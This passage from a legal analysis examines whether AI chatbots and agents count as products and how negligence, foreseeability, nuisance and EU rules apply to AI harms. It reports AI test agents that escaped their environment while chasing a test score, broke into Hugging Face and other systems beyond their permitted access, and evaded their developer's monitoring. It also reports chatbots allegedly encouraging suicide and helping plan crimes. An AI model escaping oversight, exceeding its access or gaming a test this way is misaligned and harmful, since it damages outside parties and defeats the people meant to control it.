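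Conway started from the rule that ideas and words are not products. She then turned to *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), in which a Lyft driver hit the plaintiff, who claimed the app had distracted the driver. The Florida trial judge held that the app was a product because the claim arose from a defect in the app itself, not from any idea it conveyed.

In her complaint, Garcia objected both to what the characters said about sex and suicide and to the app's design, citing the lack of age checks and of any way to report problems, the characters' human mannerisms, and users' inability to exclude indecent content. Conway held that the app was a product for claims arising from defects in its design, but not for claims arising from ideas or expression within it. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In the same order, she declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's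 output as protected speech.

The title of law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, overstates the ruling. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* is more careful and accounts for Conway's limit. Conway was a trial judge predicting Florida law, and her prediction binds no other court. Her closest authorities were also weak. *Brookes* is another trial court's decision, and the other app case she quoted, about the dating app Grindr, was a recommendation that its court never adopted. She ruled on an app, including its sign-up process and settings. She did not say that a language model is itself a product or decide whether anything about the app was defective. The parties later settled, so no jury heard the case and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

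Conway accepted that conversations with the characters may have ultimately harmed Sewell, but she said the design defects had made those conversations possible. This reasoning has a gap, because a chatbot's design makes everything it writes possible. If that link is enough, the exception for ideas and expression protects almost nothing. If it isn't, a court has to decide how much of a death to attribute to a missing age check and how much to the chatbot's words.

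### Social media verdicts

Plaintiffs have tested the same distinction between design and content on a much larger scale against social media companies, and California judges have disagreed. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a state judge found that Facebook, as a platform connecting its users, was more like a service than a product, though she did not consider its recommendation algorithm. Later that year, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees thousands of cases about young people's use of social media, examined each alleged defect separately and let product liability claims proceed over functions she could compare to features of physical objects.

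The first large verdict came from a state court in March 2026, when a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. One campaigner quoted in Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) took the verdict to mean the end of the industry's "free rein". The award was $6 million, according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. In June the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict. The companies appealed in July, according to NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026).

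Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees the coordinated California cases, had dismissed the strict products liability claims in 2023 and let negligence claims continue, so the jury judged how careful the companies had been. Commentators often call the result a product design verdict, which is misleading. The verdict is good evidence that jurors will blame an app's design for a user's injuries. It does not indicate whether an app is a product, and the appeal may not settle that question either.

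The biggest payment also left open whether courts will classify software as a product. In August 2026, a trial of several states' claims against Meta began in Oakland before Judge Gonzalez Rogers. *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (Bansal, 2026) explains that the claims rested on consumer protection law and a federal law on children's privacy, and that the jury would only advise the judge. Meta ended the trial within days by agreeing to pay $17 billion and add safety measures. AP's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) describes the deal as covering 47 states. Forecasters can learn from the deal what a company will pay to avoid a judgment.

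### The ChatGPT injury suits

The next important ruling may come from San Francisco. By December 1, 2026, 33 lawsuits against OpenAI were before Judge Ethan Schulman, most alleging strict products liability, negligence and wrongful death, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In one of the newest suits, a father from Lebanon alleges that ChatGPT romanticised death in conversations with his 15-year-old son and helped him schedule posts to appear after his suicide. OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is a service. The families say its design is defective because the company chose to make it emotionally intimate at the expense of safety.

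Schulman can find support for either answer. Kuhl, in another California trial court, dismissed the products claims, while Gonzalez Rogers, in federal court, ruled the other way, and neither ruling binds him. The families emphasize design, the approach that worked in *Garcia*. OpenAI can reply that ChatGPT provides each user with an individual service and that the harm lay in what it wrote.

Some newer suits depend more heavily on content. In October 2026 the parents of a woman with epilepsy alleged that ChatGPT had written a schedule for reducing the medication that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. This is close to the mushroom case, except that the encyclopedia gave every reader the same text, while ChatGPT allegedly wrote a plan for one patient. Because of that difference, a judge could treat the program as a tool, like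 the aviation chart, or could equally treat the plan as professional advice, which is a service. The parents' own allegation that ChatGPT was practising medicine without a licence supports the second view.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, mainly for making false claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The suits also mention rogue agents that commit computer crimes, and Iowa's includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. A deception claim can succeed whether or not ChatGPT is a product, but private victims must still bring their own claims.

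### Would an ordinary user expect this?

If a court accepts that an AI agent is a product, the plaintiff must identify a defect. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as a crack in a bottle. This category fits AI poorly because every customer uses the same model. A plaintiff could argue that a destructive act departed from the developer's published rules for the model, but the developer would answer that the system ran as built. Most cases will therefore be about design or warnings.

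Under the older test for a design defect, called the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary user would expect when using it in a normal way. Florida's supreme court reaffirmed this test in 2015 and declined to require proof that a safer design existed. California also uses it, but only where people know from everyday experience how safe a product should be. For example, jurors can decide without an expert that a car should not explode at a traffic light, but they may need one to decide how its frame should bend in a crash.

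In the cloud-agent hypothetical, a business asks an agent to cut its computing costs, and the agent destroys another company's data. The plaintiff would compare the failure to a car exploding, arguing that nobody who asks for a smaller bill expects the agent to break into another company's system. The developer would argue that the court should use a more technical test because jurors have no everyday experience of how agents with broad access to a computer network behave.

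The victim can probably still bring a claim despite not being a consumer of the agent, since Florida and many other states extend strict liability to bystanders whom a defect could foreseeably injure. Changing expectations are a bigger difficulty. After a year of news about agents escaping from tests, a developer could say that everyone knows they sometimes misbehave. A product with a bad reputation would then pass the consumer expectations test more easily. Conversely, a developer that advertises its agent as reliable enough to work unsupervised gives the plaintiff evidence of what customers expected.

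The business that deployed the agent has a simpler defence. Strict products liability does not apply to it because it used the agent but did not sell it.

### Risk, utility and the alternative design

Many states instead use the risk-utility test, which weighs a design's risks against its benefits. In the third Restatement's version, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. California's version is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

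If an AI agent deletes a stranger's data, that behaviour came out of training, in which the developer adjusts billions of numbers until the model does well on many tasks. Nobody at the developer chose the behaviour the way a carmaker chooses where to put the fuel tank, but the developer did choose the training data, the behaviour it rewarded and the tests the model had to pass before release. A plaintiff could argue that a model trained to stop and ask when it reached the limits of its task would have been safer. That is a real alternative design, but the argument is hard to prove because retraining a large model can be very expensive and may change its behaviour in other ways.

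Comparing existing models is cheaper. An expert could give the same task many times to the defendant's agent and to a competitor's agent or an earlier version. Suppose the defendant's agent enters another company's system in 40 of 10,000 trials and the other model does so in 2. The other model's rate is 95% lower, which supports a finding that using it would more likely than not have avoided the loss. The developer would reply that the other model is worse at useful work, and the jury would have to weigh that too.

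Plaintiffs may find it even easier to challenge the software around the model. They could argue that the developer should have added a refusal filter, a separate program that blocks dangerous requests or actions, or a permission limit, which prevents the agent from reaching certain systems regardless of the model's output. Both seem to qualify as alternative designs, since an engineer can describe them, estimate their cost and test them without retraining the model. The missing age checks and content controls in *Garcia* were features of this kind. Defendants can object that a claim about a missing filter on a chatbot's text is really a complaint about content, but that objection is much weaker when the filter would have stopped an agent from deleting files.

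A made-up example shows how the weighing might work. Suppose that in one job out of a million, the agent destroys an outsider's data worth $10 million. The average loss is then $10 per job. The developer could have made any one of these changes:

| Change to the agent | Share of losses prevented | Loss avoided per job | Cost per job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block access to anything outside the customer's account | 80% | $8 | $2 |
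| Require a person's approval before any deletion | 90% | $9 | $6 |
| Add a refusal filter that wrongly stops 2% of jobs, each worth $200 | 30% | $3 | $4 |

The access limit is clearly worth having. The approval step is also worth having compared with doing nothing, but it costs $4 more than the access limit and prevents only $1 more in losses. The filter costs more than it saves, so a developer that left it out would have a good defence on these numbers. Jurors do not normally fill in such a table, and the parties would dispute the real figures. The developer holds most of the records needed to estimate them, so it is especially valuable for a plaintiff to survive a motion to dismiss and get access to those records.

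The developer's best answer may be that the agent as sold included the safer design, because the developer offered the access limit and the business switched it off. The plaintiff could respond that the limit should have been harder to remove, or that the developer knew most customers removed it. If the business bought the agent from another firm that had built it on the developer's model, the model is a component. Under the Restatement, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in building it into a product that was defective as a result. A developer that helps large customers set up their agents therefore takes on more risk than one that only sells access.

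### Warnings

A product can also be defective because the seller failed to warn of a foreseeable risk. In *Garcia* this claim survived because the mother alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. The defendants objected that she had not shown any habit of reading warnings or restricting his technology. Conway found no authority requiring a plaintiff to allege that, but the defendants could raise the point again at trial. Under Florida law, a plaintiff who ignored existing warnings, or who already knew the risk, cannot show that a missing warning caused the injury.

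In the cloud-agent case, the warning would have gone to the business, so the victim would have to prove that the business would have acted on it, for example by limiting the agent's access. A specific warning, such as "this agent may use any password it finds to enter other systems", might well have led the business to act. A general statement that AI can make mistakes probably would not have, and it would also do little to protect the developer.

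Developers often publish test results that describe how their models misbehave. These reports can count as warnings if customers see and understand them, but they also prove that the developer knew about the risk. Under the Restatement, a warning does not usually excuse a seller that could reasonably have removed the danger through a safer design. This matters most when whoever is at risk never sees the warning, such as a company whose data is destroyed by someone else's AI agent.

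Litigants also dispute whether a developer must warn people about a dangerous user. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has argued in a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack. That duty differs from the duty to tell customers about a product's hazards, and a court could accept one and reject the other.

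### Updates after the sale

US courts generally judge a product's design as it was when the product left the seller's control. That moment is easy to identify for a ladder, but a developer that runs an agent on its own servers never gives up control and may change the agent every week. A plaintiff would probably argue that each version is a new product, or that each use is a new sale. If a court agrees, the developer cannot defend against a claim over a June accident by showing that the agent met January's standards.

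Updates also create evidence. If the developer adds an access limit a week after the data loss, this looks to the victim like proof that a better design was available. The Federal Rules of Evidence bar plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove a defect, so as not to discourage repairs, but plaintiffs may use it to show that the fix was feasible if the developer denies this. California's state courts allow such evidence to prove a defect in strict liability cases, so the same lawsuit could be stronger there than in a federal court in California.

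A seller may also have to warn customers about a danger it discovers after the sale. Under the Restatement, this duty depends on whether the risk is serious enough, whether the seller can identify the people who need the warning, and whether it can reach them. An AI developer with a list of active accounts can identify and reach its customers more easily than a toaster maker can. The Restatement limits the duty to recall a product more tightly, mostly to cases where the government has ordered a recall or the seller has started one voluntarily. But the reasons for that limit, chiefly the cost of finding and repairing old products, are weak when the developer can change every copy at once.

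### The European rules

The European Union has settled by legislation much of what US judges still dispute. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, which according to the preamble includes AI systems and software accessed through the cloud. Member states must apply the directive to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. An agent released in November 2026 would fall under the old 1985 rules, at least until an update changes it enough to count as a new product.

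A product is defective under the directive if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after release. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. A manufacturer that still controls the software also cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose only after release if an update, or the lack of a necessary safety update, caused it.

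The directive also makes claims easier to prove. Pre-trial exchange of documents is routine in the United States but limited in most of Europe. Under the new rules, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
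- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

In technically complex cases where proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure, a further presumption applies if the claimant shows that a defect, or its causal link to the harm, is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the member state has abolished that defence.

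Even so, the victim in the cloud-agent hypothetical would get nothing under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the directive does not cover data used for professional purposes. A family whose photographs an agent destroyed could sue, as could a person with a medically recognised psychological injury. A company that lost $10 million of business data would have to rely on a contract, if it had one, or on national rules about fault.

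The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's proven fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Union will therefore have strong common rules for injured consumers but no common rules specifically for businesses harmed by other people's AI agents.

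The same problem with ideas and information arises in Europe, where the preamble to the new directive says that information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice decided a case much like the one about mushrooms. A newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours when the writer meant minutes, and the court held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A European chatbot developer may try to rely on that decision, but a chatbot, unlike the newspaper's writer, is software, which the directive counts as a product.

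### The case against strict liability for AI

The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the Florida ruling would encourage more suits. He thought early wins might give plaintiffs false hope, but also that their lawyers might "overrun and extinguish the AI industry". Extinction looks unlikely so far, because the industry has grown quickly along with the number of cases, and even strict liability requires proof of a defect.

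A more specific worry is that AI has benefits its developers cannot charge for. If a medical chatbot helps a thousand people and harms one, the developer may collect a small fee from each user but face a large judgment for the one it harmed. It might withdraw the service even though people were better off with it. The risk-utility test partly addresses this worry, since the jury must count the benefits to all users. The consumer expectations test addresses it less well, because it depends on what an ordinary user expected, not on whether the product was worth having. The objection is therefore stronger in Florida than in states that require an alternative design.

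Developers also argue that a general-purpose agent is too flexible for products law, because they cannot predict every task, while the business that deploys the agent knows its own systems and can limit the agent's access. This is persuasive when the injured party is the customer, since companies can divide such risks by contract. But a contract does not help a stranger who never signed it and had no chance to set the agent's permissions, which is the situation that led courts to extend strict liability to bystanders.

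The most important objection for forecasting is that calling AI a product makes little difference. Whether a reasonable alternative design existed is very close to the negligence question of whether a reasonable developer would have adopted it. Strict liability still helps plaintiffs because they can sue every seller in the chain, need not show what the developer knew or how it made its decisions, and in California can shift the burden of proof. But the Los Angeles plaintiff won $6 million over the design of two apps after the judge had thrown out the products claims. A ruling in San Francisco that ChatGPT is a service would be a real setback for the families suing OpenAI, but their negligence claims could still reach a jury.

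## Negligence and foreseeability when an AI system acts on its own

Negligence is about human conduct, but when an AI agent does something nobody asked for, no person chose the harmful act. The plaintiff therefore has to find an earlier human choice, such as skipping a test or leaving an agent unwatched, and connect it to the harm.

### Duty and the cost of care

In California, everyone is responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of "ordinary care or skill", as the California Senate Judiciary Committee restated in its analysis of a 2025 AI bill. Courts there presume that a duty exists and make exceptions for whole categories of conduct. A judge would therefore consider whether developers in general should take care when they test or release agents that can break into computers. A developer is unlikely to win by arguing that it owed no duty if someone is hurt or physical property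 is damaged, but it has a much better chance if the loss is purely financial.

The best-known test for breach comes from a shipping accident. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while its attendant was ashore. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the loss (L). Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

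B < P × L

Suppose a developer could monitor its test agents around the clock for $2 million a year. Without monitoring, there is a 4% chance each year that agents escape and do $100 million of damage to outsiders. Monitoring would cut this chance to 1%, reducing the expected loss from $4 million to $1 million. Since this prevents $3 million of expected loss for $2 million, the developer is negligent if it doesn't monitor. A second monitoring team, also costing $2 million, might reduce the chance from 1% to 0.5%. That would prevent only $500,000 of expected loss, so the developer isn't negligent if it doesn't add the second team.

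If an escaped agent could do $100 million of damage, a $2 million precaution is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an escape by more than two percentage points. If the agent could do $1 billion of damage, the precaution only has to lower that chance by more than 0.2 points. A developer therefore has to take more care as its agents become more capable, even if they misbehave no more often than before.

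Jurors usually hear about a "reasonable person" rather than the formula, and they already know that the accident happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (1995), Kamin and Rachlinski gave people evidence about whether a city should guard against a flood. Three quarters of those who judged before any flood thought one too unlikely to justify the expense. Most of those who judged after a flood found the city negligent for not taking precautions. A forecaster who carefully estimates B, P and L as they stood before an accident will therefore probably underestimate how often juries find a breach.

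Following industry practice is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for not having radios that could have warned their crews of a storm, although few tugs carried them. An AI developer can show that its competitors tested agents the same way, but a jury may decide that they were all careless.

Negligence law also leaves some harm uncompensated. In the example, a 1% chance of a $100 million loss remains after the developer has done everything reasonable, and if the loss occurs, the victims must bear it. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* suggests that companies consider whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk from agents. One alternative is the old rule of strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. It applies when an activity remains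 highly risky despite reasonable care and is not in common use. Testing agents with advanced hacking skills might qualify, but an office assistant that millions of people use almost certainly would not. Courts have kept the category small and mostly limited it to physical harm, so plaintiffs are unlikely to succeed with this argument.

### Evidence of what the developer knew

In a negligence case, foreseeability helps a judge decide whether there was a duty, affects the probability of harm (P) in Hand's formula, and limits how far liability extends. The test is what a reasonable developer would have anticipated, so a developer can't avoid liability by failing to think about a danger. Still, the most persuasive evidence that a danger was foreseeable is usually that the developer did think about it.

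Internal tests and incident logs can supply that evidence. Suppose a log shows that agents left their test environment 80 times in a year and reached an outside company's system in four of those cases. A developer planning a similar year of testing should expect about four more intrusions. It would then struggle to argue that the next one was unforeseeable, and the plaintiff's expert could use that figure in the formula. Logs can also help the defence. A developer that ran an agent 100,000 times without an escape has good evidence that the risk looked small and that it took care to check.

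A published safety policy that promises continuous monitoring is evidence that the company saw the danger and considered monitoring practical. Breaking the policy does not alone prove negligence, because a company may promise more than the law requires. But a jury will want to know why the company didn't do what it had said was necessary.

Jurors may not need much of this evidence. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat an AI system's unexpected behaviour as foreseeable evidence of poor safeguards, and advises companies to document their risk controls. The warning is a consultant's opinion, not a finding from trials, but it fits the research on hindsight.

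### The Hugging Face break-in

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI announced that its escaped test agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion the week before and blamed an autonomous agent system, but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). No person had directed the attack, and Mondaq's legal commentary *When AI Becomes the Hacker* describes the agents as pursuing a high score on a test.

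The attack lasted about two and a half days. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report in which people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI had not noticed it. A plaintiff could use this to argue both breach and factual cause. If a reasonable monitoring system would have raised an alarm after six hours, OpenAI could have prevented most of the attack, though perhaps not the initial entry. The court would then have to separate the damage done in the first six hours from the damage done later.

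Hugging Face has the most obvious claim for damages. In July its chief executive asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done and for $100 million in computing power. The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports that neither demand was a lawsuit and that OpenAI had not agreed to either. If the two companies settle privately, the best-documented accident involving AI agents so far may produce no ruling on what a developer owes its victim.

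### The exact act or the kind of harm

The main dispute about foreseeability is how precisely a developer must have been able to anticipate what happened. A court can find the same event foreseeable or unforeseeable depending on how specifically it describes it. Suppose an agent told to cut a cloud bill deletes a stranger's archive. The court could describe this as an agent causing some harm, which almost anyone could foresee, or as that particular agent deleting that particular archive on that day, which nobody could.

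American courts mostly ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car left the road in Los Angeles and hit a phone booth where a jammed door had trapped a man. The phone company said it could not have anticipated an allegedly drunk driver. California's supreme court let the case go to a jury. It was enough that the company could foresee a car hitting someone in the booth, and a car had already hit a booth at the same spot.

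Some decisions define the category of foreseeable harm more narrowly. In *Doughty v. Turner Manufacturing* (1964), an English case, a worker knocked a lid into a vat of very hot liquid. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but a chemical reaction that nobody knew about made the liquid erupt a minute or two later and burn another worker. The injured worker lost the case. An AI developer could similarly argue that it anticipated wrong answers and wasted money but not a coordinated attack by hundreds of agents.

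Developers can reasonably object to a very general test of foreseeability. A general-purpose agent can do almost anything a person can do with a computer, so if only "harm by computer" has to be foreseeable, every accident will meet the requirement. Plaintiffs can reply that a very specific test would be worse, because the developer with the least predictable agent would have the best defence.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the defendant's conduct careless. Its classic example is an adult who gives a loaded gun to a child. If the child drops the gun on a friend's foot and breaks a toe, the adult is not liable for the injury, since giving a child the gun was careless because someone could be shot.

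Suppose the developer in the cloud-agent hypothetical was careless because it did not restrict which systems the agent could enter. Such a restriction is meant to prevent unauthorised entry and damage to outsiders' data, so that harm falls within the risk that made the omission careless, even if the agent got in by an unusual route. If the agent had instead sent the police a false report, the missing restriction might have been irrelevant, and the victim of the report would then have to identify some other careless act.

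This approach is the most likely to prevail, partly because it resembles what courts already do and partly because it lets a judge leave the details to a jury. It also makes timing important, because courts judge foreseeability as of when the defendant acted. A developer that released an agent in 2024 could more plausibly say that nobody expected it to attack other companies. After July 2026 that argument is very weak for break-ins, but it may still work for kinds of harm that have not yet occurred.

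### Superseding causes and California's AB 316

A superseding cause is a later event that breaks the legal link between the defendant's carelessness and the harm. A builder who leaves a hole uncovered is liable if a passer-by falls in, but has a good argument that the murder is a superseding cause if a murderer pushes the passer-by in. The argument fails when the later event is what the defendant should have guarded against. For example, a locksmith who fits a faulty lock can't claim that a burglary is a superseding cause, because the lock was meant to prevent burglary.

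A developer would have a fairly weak argument that its agent's decision was a superseding cause, like the intervention of an independent person. The developer created the agent, and the danger that it will depart from its instructions is one of the main reasons for testing it.

California has barred the simplest form of the defence that an AI system acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316 became law on October 13, 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on January 1, 2026, adding section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. The section prevents any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from asserting as a defence that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*).

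The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". Its narrowness matters more, because the section expressly lets defendants present any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was at fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on such defences and evidence. The plaintiff must still prove every element of the claim.

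A developer in California therefore can't avoid liability by telling a jury that the agent, not the company, caused the harm, but it can still argue that no reasonable company could have foreseen what the agent did. Both arguments will often rest on the same facts, since the developer was surprised because the agent acted without instructions. Judges will have to decide when evidence of surprise becomes the forbidden defence. They will probably admit most of it, because the statute expressly protects evidence about foreseeability.

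The lawsuit that a public interest group filed against OpenAI in September shows how much a plaintiff still has to prove. The group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, relies on section 1714.46 and on a California computer crime law that covers anyone who "knowingly" enters a computer system without permission, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". Section 1714.46 prevents OpenAI from answering that the agents acted autonomously, but it does not establish that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. The group alleges that the company knew hundreds of agents were out of control, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. That is not quite the same as knowing that the agents were inside Hugging Face's computers, so this case too raises the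 dispute over how specific the knowledge must be. Ordinary negligence would be easier to prove because it does not require knowledge.

### People v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco on November 16, 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two state laws. One prohibits unfair competition, which it defines to include unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The other lets public officials act against a public nuisance, meaning something that unreasonably interferes with the health, safety or comfort of a considerable number of people.

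The complaint rejects the idea of "rogue" AI and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models could take destructive and deceptive actions, yet deliberately left out or removed safeguards while experimenting with the models. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's computing resources. It allegedly learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The complaint adds that OpenAI's agents were later found to have attacked other targets, including foreign government databases of health information and OpenAI's own infrastructure.

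Bonta also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the most damaging allegation, but its weight depends on when the incidents happened and how serious they were. Only incidents before July help show that OpenAI should have expected the attack, though later ones suggest that the danger continues. An agent briefly opening a forbidden web page would have given OpenAI little reason to expect a cyberattack.

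The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring called for in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026). This failure would help show, for the unfair competition claim, that OpenAI's promises were deceptive, even if the monitoring it did have was reasonable.

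OpenAI replied that other major labs face the same challenge. That is a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but as a legal defence it may hurt OpenAI's case, because a danger that every lab has identified is foreseeable. OpenAI also pointed to its work since July, which Boone lists as publishing technical and independent reports, strengthening safeguards and creating a framework for identifying agents that depart from the company's instructions. That work helps OpenAI more, because a judge may see less need for an order if the company has already fixed the problem.

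Besides the profits and the changes to OpenAI's practices, the state wants an order to abate (remove) the nuisance, along with civil penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The size of the penalty depends mostly on how the court counts violations. If each of the 80 losses of control counts as a violation, the total is $200,000 per defendant. If each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents reportedly took against Hugging Face counts, the total is about $44 million per defendant. Deceptive statements can lead to even larger penalties. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson after counting individual misleading communications about its pelvic mesh implants.

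### Why a nuisance claim is different

A company suing for damages must prove that the developer's carelessness caused it a loss. The developer can argue that the company's own security was poor, or that the law does not compensate that type of loss. A state suing over a public nuisance can avoid most of these problems. It must show that the defendant is responsible for a substantial and unreasonable danger to the public, but it does not have to put a value on any victim's data. The remedy mainly addresses future harm, and none of the money has to go to Hugging Face.

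California is a favourable place for a nuisance claim. In 2017 a state appeals court upheld nuisance liability against three companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing the danger, and they later settled for $305 million. Courts in other states are more sceptical. Oklahoma's supreme court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover making and selling a lawful product.

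Bonta's claim avoids part of the Oklahoma objection because it concerns what OpenAI did in its own tests, not a product it sold. In that respect it resembles a traditional nuisance case about factory smoke. The claim is weaker on whether the nuisance was public. OpenAI can argue that each break-in harmed a particular company and that a series of private injuries is not a public nuisance. The state's answer is that anyone with a computer connected to the internet is exposed.

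Florida's attorney general brought a broader mix of claims in a June 2026 suit about ChatGPT. The suit combines public nuisance with negligence, strict liability and deception, and seeks damages as well as penalties (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). A federal judge sent it back to state court in September (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026). Florida's case is therefore more likely than California's to produce a ruling on negligence, though that ruling would concern a chatbot, not an autonomous agent.

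A victory for California would not automatically entitle Hugging Face or anyone else to compensation. But if a court finds after a trial that the attack was foreseeable, a later plaintiff could ask another judge to stop OpenAI from disputing that point again. A settlement without an admission would not give later plaintiffs a finding to rely on.

### When a user commits a crime

Sometimes the later event is a crime by the person using the AI system. The leading example is the litigation over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026, claiming that ChatGPT had helped plan the attack (AI Law Wiki, *News May 12 2026*, 2026). A survivor filed another federal suit in August (Sutton, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*, 2026).

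OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting. It denies that ChatGPT is a product and says that chatbots aren't liable when someone uses factual information to commit a crime, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. It also denies any duty to warn and has raised a free speech defence. News reports up to early December 2026 did not mention a ruling on these motions.

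People generally have no duty to protect strangers from someone else's crime. The main exception is a special relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), California's supreme court held that a therapist whose patient threatens to kill someone may have to take steps to protect the intended victim. A Florida appeals court declined to follow that decision in 1991, so a claim there that OpenAI should have alerted the police faces a difficult precedent. British Columbia similarly alleges that OpenAI failed to report the violent ChatGPT activity of the attacker in a school shooting in the province, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

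The Florida plaintiffs have a better argument if they focus on what ChatGPT did. Florida's supreme court held in *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a defendant has a duty when its conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk, even if it could not foresee the particular accident. In *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997), the court held that a shop could be liable for selling a rifle to a visibly drunk man who then shot his former girlfriend. His crime did not excuse the shop, because the danger of selling a gun to a drunk buyer is that he will misuse it.

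The K-Mart clerk could see the customer, but OpenAI's employees may not see a ChatGPT conversation until after the crime. The plaintiffs will argue that OpenAI should have acted on warning signs in the chat, and OpenAI will respond that millions of people ask innocent questions about guns and campuses. The outcome may depend on how explicit the conversations were. If the gunman asked only for facts he could have found in a library, OpenAI has a strong case for dismissal. If he revealed his intention and ChatGPT continued to help, a judge could reasonably send the case to a jury.

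The same reasoning would apply to a user who tells an agent to steal from a bank account, but the developer would be more likely to be held liable. The agent carries out the theft instead of only supplying information, and the developer usually has a chance to block it.

### The economic loss rule

Even a victim who can prove carelessness, causation and foreseeability may lose because of the type of harm. Under the economic loss rule, negligence law generally does not compensate purely financial loss without injury to a person or damage to property. One reason is that financial losses spread widely. If a careless driver blocks a bridge, thousands of people may lose business, and their combined claims could be far out of proportion to the mistake. Another reason is that companies can often allocate financial risks by contract.

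In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), California's supreme court held that a gas company owed local businesses no duty to protect them from purely financial loss, even though the harm was easy to foresee. A leak from the company's storage site had driven thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles suburb, and the businesses lost their customers. A shop that loses a day's sales because an AI agent has disabled its payment provider would probably fail in a negligence claim for the same reason.

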